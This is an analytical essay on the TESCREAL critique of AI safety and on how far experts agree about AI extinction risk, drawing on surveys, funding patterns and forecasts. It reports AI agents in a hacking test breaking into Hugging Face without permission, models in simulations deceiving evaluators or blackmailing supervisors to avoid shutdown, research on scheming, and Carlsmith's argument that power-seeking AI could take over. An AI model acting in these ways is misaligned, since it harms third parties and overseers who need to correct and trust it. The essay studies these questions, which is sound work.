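Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres (2024) made this claim in *The TESCREAL bundle*, an article in the online journal *First Monday*. Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Torres is a philosopher and former longtermist. They asked why so many organisations want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an imagined system more intelligent than anything that exists.

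### What Gebru and Torres argue

TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements that Gebru and Torres consider closely connected. Ozy Brennan (2024), in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a critical reply in the magazine *Asterisk*, describes them roughly as follows:

1. Transhumanism: people should use technology to enhance themselves, for instance by living indefinitely.
2. Extropianism: people should settle space and create, or become, new kinds of minds.
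3. Singularitarianism: humans will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
4. Cosmism: nearly the same as extropianism.
5. Rationalism: a community that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to help people reason and decide better.
6. Effective altruism: a community that uses evidence and reason to do as much good as possible.
7. Longtermism: the effects of our actions on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

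In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jaiswal (2025) explains how Gebru and Torres connect these movements to eugenics. They divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with Galton, tried to control who had children, and declined in the 1970s. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to alter people within a single generation. They link the movements to eugenics through transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists developed and to which the other six movements have close ties. They add that all seven share members and rich donors, expect AI to bring either paradise or extinction, and are preoccupied with IQ. They also find the eugenicists' racism and other prejudices widespread in these circles.

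Gebru and Torres conclude that nobody can make AGI safe. They argue that engineers can test a system with a defined job because they know what it is supposed to do, but could never draw up suitable tests for a system that is supposed to do anything. They therefore want researchers to build systems for specific tasks instead. They also think that talk of extinction helps AI companies pose as protectors of humanity while selling unsafe products and avoiding responsibility for the harm.

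Gebru and Torres's argument about testing does not depend on eugenics, and it resembles a view held within AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes a conception of the field as a technical branch of safety engineering and contrasts it with a broader one. Companies can test a general system for particular dangers, such as whether it helps people make weapons, but Gebru and Torres are right that such tests miss the uses nobody thought of.

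### Three arguments in the comparison

The comparison with eugenics combines three arguments that need different evidence:

1. Descent. The ideas behind AI safety came from eugenicists. This needs documents showing that each generation took its ideas from the one before.
2. Shared content. People in the field believe things that eugenicists believed, for example that one scale can rank everyone's intelligence, or that humanity needs improving. This needs their current writings, and evidence that their claims about AI rely on those beliefs.
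3. Shared social form. A rich and uniform elite claims scientific authority over everyone's future. This needs facts about who pays, who decides and who has no say.

### How good the line of descent is

Julian Huxley, who signed the Geneticists' Manifesto, is the strongest link between eugenics and transhumanism. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay. According to the University of Fribourg, he continued to promote eugenics after the Second World War and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

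The link from Huxley to later transhumanists is less certain. Globaia's simplified guide to Gebru and Torres's paper dates the word "transhumanism" to 1957 but the movement to the late 1980s, so the later transhumanists might have taken little more than the word. However, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of their leaders, named Huxley and Haldane as forerunners in his 2005 history of transhumanism. That is some evidence of influence, although members of a movement also tend to claim distinguished ancestors in retrospect.

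AI safety is connected to transhumanism through Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who have both called themselves transhumanists. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), AI safety originated with philosophers like them, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) then turned their concerns into a technical research agenda. One of the five problems in that agenda is how to stop a system from doing damage as a side effect of its task. The paper's example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. This problem has no obvious connection to Huxley's ideas.

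The TESCREAL account's history is also selective. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* in 1960 that we had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one we really want. The philosopher Seth Lazar has called the account highly polemical and said it ignores many other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that being polemical is in the eye of the beholder, which does not answer the objection about history. A better reply would be that Turing and Wiener did not found a field. People around Bostrom and Yudkowsky did much of the work of making AI safety a profession decades later.

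### Whether the origin matters

Even if Gebru and Torres are right about every link, it would be a genetic fallacy, the error of judging a claim by its origin, to conclude from those links that AI is not dangerous. Galton, Pearson and Fisher developed many of the statistical methods that researchers now use to detect racial bias in software, and the methods work whatever their inventors believed. Huxley was a eugenicist and a founding member of the World Wildlife Fund, but his eugenics has no bearing on whether a species is endangered.

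The same kind of argument can be made against the critics. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces their language about secular religion to Christian theology of the early and middle twentieth century. If that is right, it still doesn't refute Gebru and Torres, just as Bostrom's connection to Huxley doesn't refute Bostrom.

The origins of a belief matter to someone who cannot assess the arguments and has to rely on what experts believe. Suppose a lifelong transhumanist has a 90% chance of coming to believe in AI risk if the risk is real, and an 80% chance if it isn't. Her belief raises the odds that the risk is real by only an eighth. If the chances for an outsider are 60% and 20%, the outsider's belief triples the odds. The most informative evidence therefore comes from people who reached the conclusion without a transhumanist background.

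Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, looks like someone outside the TESCREAL bundle who supports the argument for AI risk. But when he wrote about "rogue AI" in 2023 and cited Bostrom, Gebru tweeted that he had fully aligned himself with the bundle (People of Color in Tech, 2023). If accepting the argument makes someone a member, then nobody outside the bundle can support the argument, and membership can't explain why people believe it.

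Intellectual descent alone does not show whose values guide the field today either, because people can drop their predecessors' values. Penrose, for example, succeeded Fisher in the chair of eugenics but did not adopt his opinions.

### Beliefs that both groups hold

The case for shared content is stronger in places. Gebru and Torres quote discriminatory statements by leading figures and point to support for Charles Murray, a writer known for his claims about race and IQ. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential, is more directly relevant because it belongs to the field's own literature. It lists "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that intelligent people will have too few children, as a possible danger. This is close to the second of the four claims that eugenicists combined. Bostrom gave reasons to doubt that it would matter,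 including the long rise in IQ scores, and he did not propose to stop anyone from having children.

His paper treats a badly programmed superintelligence as a separate danger, and its argument about that danger does not depend on the passage about fertility. The basic argument for AI risk needs only a few premises. Companies may build systems that outperform people at tasks that bring power, such as planning, persuasion and hacking. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that such systems do what their makers want. A system with the wrong aims might resist being switched off, and could kill a great many people. The argument does not assume that people should enhance themselves or settle space, or that clever people matter more than others.

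The argument does not need longtermism either. If there were a 1% chance that AI would kill all 8 billion people now alive, the expected number of deaths would be 80 million, without counting future generations. Brennan says that many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and that Torres's real disagreement with longtermists is about facts. Whether someone makes AI a priority depends on whether they expect it to threaten human survival within 30 years or think this far-fetched.

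Critics can still object to the word "intelligence". Eugenicists treated intelligence as a single quantity that people have more or less of, and "superintelligence" may extend the same mistake to machines. This objection does bear on whether some claims about AI risk are true. According to one well-known argument, an AI could make itself more intelligent, use the extra intelligence to improve itself again, and soon surpass people at nearly everything. That argument fails if skill at designing AI doesn't carry over to other tasks. Other arguments don't depend on this, because a system that was superb at breaking into computers but useless at everything else could still do enormous damage. Researchers can find out how far skills carry over by testing AI systems, but not by studying the history of IQ.

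Rua Williams, who teaches computing at Purdue University, makes a different argument about what eugenics and AI share in *Disabling Intelligences* (2025). According to Quinn's (2026) review of the book, Williams thinks eugenics separated worthy lives from unworthy ones and AI now does the same with minds. Williams also describes "metaeugenics", in which people absorb these standards of worth so thoroughly that they apply them to themselves.

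The examples in Williams's book come mostly from technology already in use, such as lending software that discriminates against Black mortgage applicants and systems that insurers use in ways that harm disabled people. Williams also accuses developers of a "Disability Diversion", in which they justify a product by saying it will help disabled people but do not design it around what those people want. This criticism does not depend on transhumanism's historical link to Huxley. It applies to the whole AI industry, so a researcher who fears losing control of AI could accept most of it. She would be more open to criticism if she thought a life's value depended on intelligence, since that view would demean the people whom eugenicists called feebleminded. But wanting to keep powerful machines under control does not commit her to that view.

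### Putting opponents in the same group

Gebru and Torres count both Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen as TESCREALists. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely because he expects AI to kill everyone, while Andreessen thinks AI will save so many lives that anyone who delays it will be responsible for deaths. Writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies in 2023, Eli Sennesh and James Hughes called the TESCREAL concept a left-wing conspiracy theory and argued that it combines philosophies with incompatible principles.

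Brennan writes for a magazine with ties to effective altruism but concedes more than they do. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections would be obvious to a medieval peasant. Brennan finds the word TESCREAL useful for pointing out such assumptions but thinks Torres is wrong to treat everyone who holds one of the beliefs as if they held them all.

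Gebru and Torres respond to this by accepting that many people working on AGI do not hold these views, and claiming only that the ideologies drive the race to build it. Torres's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* describes the quarrel between AI's boosters and its "doomers" as a split between groups with common origins. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that those who warn most loudly about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. Good evidence for this comes from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, partly by getting people interested in it.

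This shows that the warnings had an effect their author did not want, but Yudkowsky and Andreessen still want opposite policies. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, finds that people can use longtermism either to justify building AGI or to warn against it. Eugenics had similar divisions. Haldane and Davenport both thought that a society should care about its genes, but they would have given a government very different advice on compulsory sterilisation.

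*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) would keep the criticism without the grouping by distinguishing the general concept of AI safety from particular conceptions of it, as one might distinguish justice from one party's idea of justice. On this view, the TESCREAL critique applies to a conception in which AGI has a special place in human history, and other people can still develop better ones.

Brennan's reply also has a weakness, because much of it attacks Torres's other writings rather than the 2024 paper. Those writings include a call to end all attempts to control nature, which Brennan says would kill people who depend on ventilators. That may be a fair criticism of Torres, but the paper asks researchers to build well-defined systems, not to give up technology.

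### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe

The social similarity between eugenics and AI safety does not depend on Huxley or on IQ. The Harriman fortune paid for the Eugenics Record Office, and a few very rich people have paid for much of AI safety. DAIR's reading list, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, mentions a $665 million gift from one cryptocurrency investor to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict rules on AI. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines how the heads of AI companies claim authority. In a 2024 essay, Altman describes the history of AI as a progression from melted sand to computer chips to intelligent machines, which makes choices by particular firms and investors look like the natural course of history.

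Eugenicists, however, asked governments to use force against people with almost no power, whereas campaigners for strict AI rules want governments to restrain some of the world's richest companies. The comparison to eugenicists fits the companies better, since they are making decisions that affect everyone while consulting very few people.

To measure what AI safety research leaves out, Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, based on titles and abstracts. Safety research grew from 0.5% of papers to 6.4%. Of the 2,182 safety papers, only eight mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

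Their definitions explain part of this result. The models had to assign each paper to one category, and the definition of AI ethics included discrimination while the definition of AI safety did not, so a paper mainly about racism would have counted as ethics. Papers about race are also rare in machine learning as a whole. Outside the three ethics conferences, about 114 of some 67,600 papers (0.17%) focused on race, while 0.37% of safety papers mentioned it. These percentages aren't directly comparable, since a paper can mention race without focusing on it, but they don't show that safety researchers neglect race more than other machine learning researchers do.

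Silva and Oduro have better evidence in the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. The dangers that would oblige a company to act under these frameworks are mainly weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no equivalent trigger for racial discrimination, though Nvidia's and Cohere's frameworks do cover discriminatory harm. The companies wrote them internally, without public consultation. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has defended such priorities by saying that other problems will not matter once everyone is extinct. That is true, but it does not settle how much present harm people should accept to reduce a small or uncertain risk of extinction. The answer depends on values as well as probabilities, and someone already denied a mortgage or medical care by a faulty system may answer differently from a donor.

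The argument from social form is therefore the one that bears on whose values guide the work. It cannot show that the danger is unreal, because a rich and unrepresentative group may still have estimated the risk correctly. A more representative group might accept the same estimate but choose different safeguards, or refuse to let the companies build AGI at all.

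## The warning signs applied to agreement in AI risk research

A reader who can't check the arguments about AI risk has to decide how far to trust the people making them, and it helps to know first what those people agree on. Statements about what "the experts" think often combine the claims that today's AI systems sometimes act against instructions, that AI could soon speed up AI research, and that AI might cause human extinction. Some of these claims have much more expert support than others.

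### What experts agree on so far

The best-supported claim is that AI systems sometimes act against instructions. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could hack. Hundreds of them worked together to reach the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The staff running the test did not know, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Other companies then disclosed similar incidents. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) mentions simulations in which models tried to deceive evaluators, or to blackmail fictional supervisors who were about to shut them down.

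These incidents do not show that existing AI systems could permanently escape human control. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, judged in February 2026 that existing systems lacked the capabilities to do so but were improving in relevant areas. The report predates the attack on Hugging Face, but some of the most worried researchers still say something similar. According to Common Dreams, Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic, said in September that "the risk from present models is low" and that he and others earnestly believe AI could kill all humans if it continues to develop.

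Many researchers also accept that AI could soon speed up AI research. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories see a real risk that AI will then advance faster than people can understand or control it. Because they chose to sign, their number does not show what their colleagues think. The statement does not mention extinction, and it says that the size of the acceleration is hard to predict.

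Experts disagree about that size. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers about the feedback loop that might follow, in which better AI does better research and so produces still better AI. METR (2025) reported that some people expect such a loop to transform the economy and others doubt it. In an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, 26% thought that AI could already improve itself in this way, while 35% thought it would take between 3 and 25 years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The sample is small, but such different answers suggest that researchers disagree about the present state of the technology.

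### How far apart they are on extinction

AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth survey in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the details. AI Impacts invited people who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023 and analysed 1,580 replies. It asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

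These answers date from December 2024, and only about one in ten of the people invited replied. If those who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up about 34% of the field, not the 51% found among respondents. People also misquote the result. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) told TVW that the median researcher saw about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all", but the question also covered futures in which people survive but are powerless.

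The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) from May and June 2026. The survey covered a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly, and at 10% if AI can match the best humans at nearly everything by 2030. Extinction is much worse, so its probability should be lower still.

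Other surveys asked different questions. The MIT AI Risk Initiative asked more than 270 experts about harm in the next five years, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that researchers at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most.

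| Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,580 AI researchers, December 2024 | Chance that AI causes extinction or similar loss of power | 10% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, mid-2026 | Chance that AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% or 10% (medians), depending on AI progress |
| 59 leading figures in AI safety and existential risk, February 2026 | Chance of extinction or permanent loss of power from any cause, by 2100 | 25% (median) |
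| Over 270 experts, MIT AI Risk Initiative | Chance that AI kills over a million people or costs over $100 billion within five years, without more safeguards | 10% |
| Over 4,000 AI researchers, UCL | What worries you most about AI? | 3% named existential risk |

The last two rows are consistent with the others, because someone can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry most about something nearer. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals.

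Individuals also differ widely, which the medians don't show. The newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk by 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put it at 60–80%, others called the evidence very weak, and a third group said nobody knew enough to give a number, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

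By the usual standard of near-unanimity, there is no consensus that AI is likely to cause extinction. But many researchers agree that they can't dismiss the possibility, and 72% of those AI Impacts surveyed wanted more research on AI safety. The warning signs from the historical episodes may help in judging both this weaker agreement and the much stronger views within the AI safety community.

### Who belongs to the community

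Medicine in Clarke's day excluded the women who had most reason to doubt him. Nobody bars AI's critics from the AI safety community in that way, but people may select themselves. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, describes how this can happen. According to Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre where Ahmed presented the research, people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one community that produces and spreads its own knowledge. The researchers studied the community's career advice, web forums, forecasting, research and prize competitions.

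A student might first hear the arguments for AI risk in a university group, get advice from a charity that accepts those arguments, and later publish on a forum whose readers accept them too. Every profession trains its newcomers, so this does not show that the arguments are bad. But students who found them weak would mostly have left early, so agreement among those who stayed is poor evidence that the arguments are right. This could explain why leading figures in the community give higher estimates of the risk than other AI researchers. It might also be because they have studied the subject for longer.

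*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* measured how separate AI safety researchers are from those who work on AI ethics, such as bias and privacy. It started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics, and mapped who had written papers together. Among people with at least two such papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within the same field. About half would have been if people had chosen co-authors regardless of field, based on the number of authors who worked only on safety or only on ethics. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest co-authorship paths between the two fields.

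Some of the study's other results make the gap look smaller. When the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the same 1% still lay on 52.9% of the routes, so most of the concentration comes from a few people having many co-authors. Half of the authors with at least two papers had published on both subjects. And 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher were connected by at most five steps, which is lower than the 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers but higher than the 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers.

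The study also defines safety broadly, including work on making models easier to interpret, and leaves out the forums and preprints where people who worry about extinction publish much of their work. It therefore provides little evidence about how closed that smaller group is. Whether the field seems closed also depends on who counts as a member. Under the simplest definition in *What Is AI Safety?*, anyone who tries to reduce harm from AI is working on AI safety, so the ethics researchers are already members.

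The best answer to the charge of narrow membership is that researchers outside the AI safety community have reached similar conclusions. Hinton and Bengio made their reputations in mainstream machine learning, and neither needed the safety community for money or status. But they are only two people, and they shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger of an AI takeover is overblown. The AI Impacts survey is better evidence because it drew its sample from general AI conferences and journals.

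### Whether critics get an answer

Psychologists cited Cohen and Meehl for decades but carried on as before. Some AI safety researchers seem to have avoided critics by publishing where few people would read their work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, who in 2023 listed the reasons that researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in mainstream venues. They already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy. The AI Alignment Forum, one of their main venues, admits people only after existing members trust them, and working on alignment professionally is not enough to qualify. Language-processing researchers complain that newcomers from AI safety "reinvent" existing methods.

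There is also evidence that members look for criticism. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews in which AI safety researchers discussed their community's biggest mistakes. Their answers included relying too much on theory and being too insular, so they had noticed the problem themselves, though this doesn't mean the community has acted on it.

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panellists what share of the panel would eventually choose each of three descriptions of AI progress by 2030, then reported the answers as if they were the chances of each description coming true. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out the mistake, and the institute revised both its report and its post. This error was easier to admit than the ones Cohen had found in psychology, because correcting it did not threaten anyone's methods.

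A dispute over the AI Impacts surveys ended less clearly. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported objections to the 2023 survey, which the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich had declined to answer because of how it framed its questions. AI Impacts replied in its *FAQ* that it had randomly given respondents different versions of the question, and that the median answer to every version was 5% or 10%. This shows that the exact wording made little difference, but it does not answer the objection that any question about extinction suggests the idea to respondents, since every version asked about extinction or something similar.

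### Rules about evidence

American geologists distrusted Wegener partly because of how he argued. Some critics of AI risk make a similar objection. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could prove it wrong. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes her alongside people who expect extinction but give few details of how it would happen. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy because there are no past cases to count.

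Both points are good reasons to distrust a precise number. But requiring past cases excludes any evidence of a new kind of catastrophe, whether or not one is coming. Requiring double-blind trials excluded evidence about flossing in much the same way.

AI safety researchers may have the opposite fault of accepting weak evidence too easily. A 2025 paper quoted in Transformer compares research on "scheming", in which AI systems seem to pursue hidden goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Those researchers saw meaning in an ape's signs that sceptics put down to copying its trainers. The paper warns that most scheming studies come from a small, close-knit group whose members already believe that very powerful AI is near, and so may read too much into what a model does. The paper still takes the risk seriously, and the July attack on Hugging Face is harder to explain as over-interpretation,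 because the break-in was clear without anyone having to guess what a chatbot meant.

### Donors, companies and unpublished data

RAND's nuclear strategists worked largely in secret and mostly for the Air Force. AI safety research similarly depends heavily on one donor, Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Transformer reports that the donor has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI. A small circle of like-minded donors also pays to train many of the new researchers. Funders, researchers and company staff often work in the same buildings, and many are friends or partners. Coefficient Giving has also funded AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute, which produced two of the main surveys of what experts think.

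Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so it was paying for the article that criticised its influence. This suggests its grantees can speak fairly freely, though tolerating a critical article is weaker evidence of that than funding a research programme that contradicts the donor. Coefficient Giving's money probably affects which subjects researchers choose more than what they find. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has blamed the popularity of one approach to interpreting models on the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers.

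AI companies have a different interest, and they hold data that nobody else can see. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff went through researchers' papers looking for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects people took on. Another former researcher said that the company set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its harms. If so, the published record makes AI look safer than it is. Talk of dangerous power can also help a company impress investors, but that poorly explains why a company would disclose that its own agents had hacked another firm.

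The missing evidence from companies may weaken the surveys too. AI Impacts thinks its sample under-represents researchers at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it used. Staff may also not say publicly what they think. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that executives try to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. Morgan and Jennings also kept their doubts private, but they were less convinced of eugenics than the public supposed, while the executives Coxon described are more worried about AI than they appear. This is one person's account, and an anonymous survey of company staff would be a better test.

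Donors who worry about AI and companies that sell it have opposing interests, much as the Army and the Air Force did over Soviet missiles, but researchers who depend on the donors can't see most of the companies' data. Outside evaluators could check that data if they had full access. METR's investigation of the July attack is a start. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for independent evaluators to assess models. But METR's founder and several of its researchers came from AI companies, so its independence is mainly financial and legal.

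### Forecasts that can fail

Clarke never tested his theory, and nobody could fully test the nuclear war plans. Much of AI risk research is easier to test, because AI changes quickly enough to prove people wrong. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted that Americans would report $25 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2026 if AI progressed slowly and $31 billion if it progressed rapidly. The 2025 figure was nearly $21 billion, and the FBI will publish the 2026 figure within months. The institute has also run surveys on METR's measure of how long a task AI systems can complete (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*) and on the automation of AI research (*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*). It has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

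Expert opinion has moved the same way. In 2016, researchers surveyed by AI Impacts thought there was an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. By the end of 2024, that date was 2042. But when AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same question, the date was 2098. The researchers do not have a settled view of the future, since their answers differ by 56 years depending on the wording.

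None of these tests addresses the claim about extinction. A forecaster could predict every benchmark correctly and still be wrong about whether capable machines will turn against people. The institute's experts also expect smaller disasters to come first, giving a 62% chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. Such an event would show that AI can cause serious harm, but some forecasters thought it would also lead governments to impose protections that would make a larger catastrophe less likely.

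### Policy and the pace of development

States passed sterilisation laws while geneticists were still arguing about heredity, but governments have so far done much less about AI than its loudest critics want. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. However, TVW reports that President Trump has signed orders to limit state regulation and prefers companies to voluntarily let intelligence agencies examine models before release.

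Researchers disagree about how fast AI should develop. When AI Impacts asked them which pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. These results don't show agreement on a compulsory slowdown, but they give no more support to the race to build more powerful systems that companies and governments are pursuing by default. *Pacing the Frontier* avoids much of this disagreement by asking for the tools to slow development if that proves necessary.

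Legislators who act early on AI also take a different kind of risk from those who acted early on eugenics. Sterilisation was usually permanent, whereas a company can resume work after a pause. But patients might meanwhile miss treatments that AI would have helped to find, and a government that gained control over AI might be slow to give it up.

### Sceptics and the opponents of drift

Looking for the warning signs only among people who fear AI would be biased, because some of those who dismiss the danger resemble the geologists who rejected continental drift. Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that a system with almost any goal has reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. The experts least worried about AI were the least familiar with such ideas, as Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers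 Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) notes. American geologists likewise tended to be sure that drift was wrong without having seen the rocks in South Africa.

But Field's result could also arise because people who find an idea silly don't usually read more about it. People who know a lot about astrology, for example, are more likely than others to believe in it. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to teach the arguments to a random group of sceptics and see how many changed their minds.

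The dispute over how AI would kill everyone resembles the earlier one over what could move continents. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Scripps News that a much more intelligent system could trick someone into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, replied that making a virus requires the right order, temperature and surroundings at every step, and that the attempt would probably fail. Jeffreys was right that the forces Wegener proposed were far too weak, but the continents had moved anyway. Xing may likewise be right about viruses without showing that AI is safe. Still, asking for a mechanism is not in itself a sign of a closed mind, since physicists were right about cold fusion when they asked where the neutrons were.

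Sceptics have interests as well. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, and Meta would lose money if governments restricted the most powerful models. He has also said that control of AI by a few companies or governments is a greater danger, and someone who feared extinction could agree that this would be bad.

Researchers can think a theory is worth pursuing without accepting it. Most of the AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey want more work on safety, whatever they think about the risk of extinction. A sceptic who opposed such research would have a weaker case than one who only thought the worst outcomes unlikely.

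### A claim that rests on observation

If a reader decides that the AI safety community shows every warning sign, how much this should matter depends on the claim. One example is the claim that AI agents have broken into computers they had no permission to enter.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that someone had attacked it. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face did not need a theory about AI to notice an intrusion, and OpenAI had good reason to hope someone else was responsible. METR then gave its own account, and other companies reported similar incidents.

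The accounts of the victim and the company responsible support the claim without any evidence from METR, whose staff may have friends at OpenAI and share donors with people who expect the end of the world. The warning signs would matter more for details that depend on METR's reading of the agents' messages, such as its conclusion that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them.

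### A claim that rests on argument

Now take the claim that AI has a serious chance of permanently taking power from humanity. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who then worked for Open Philanthropy, set out one of the most careful arguments for it in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He divided it into six steps and estimated how likely each was by 2070, assuming the earlier ones had happened:

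| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts strategically, at a reasonable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power than to build attractive ones that do | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% |
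| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's six numbers gives about 5%. Raising the two 40% estimates to 60% would give about 12%, and lowering them to 20% would give about 1%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the argument, and their totals ranged from far below 1% to more than 75%.

No experiment available in 2021 could have shown which of the reviewers was right, because each had to judge how hard it is to control a machine that nobody had built. If the people making such judgments have read the same books and learned from the same teachers, their estimates may all be too high or too low on the same steps, and their agreement would hide the mistake. Yudkowsky has objected to multiplying estimates for each step, because many cautious guesses tend to produce a small number and the method leaves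 out other routes to the same disaster. Readers also have to rely on judgment in assessing this objection, so it matters who they are and whether anyone is free to disagree.

Some of Carlsmith's steps have since become easier to check. A reader who raises the first two to 95% each because of progress since 2021, and leaves the rest alone, gets an overall probability of about 9%. The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence about whether systems in use will cause unintended damage. It is much weaker evidence about whether they could take power permanently, because people discovered the attack within days and OpenAI contained the agents.
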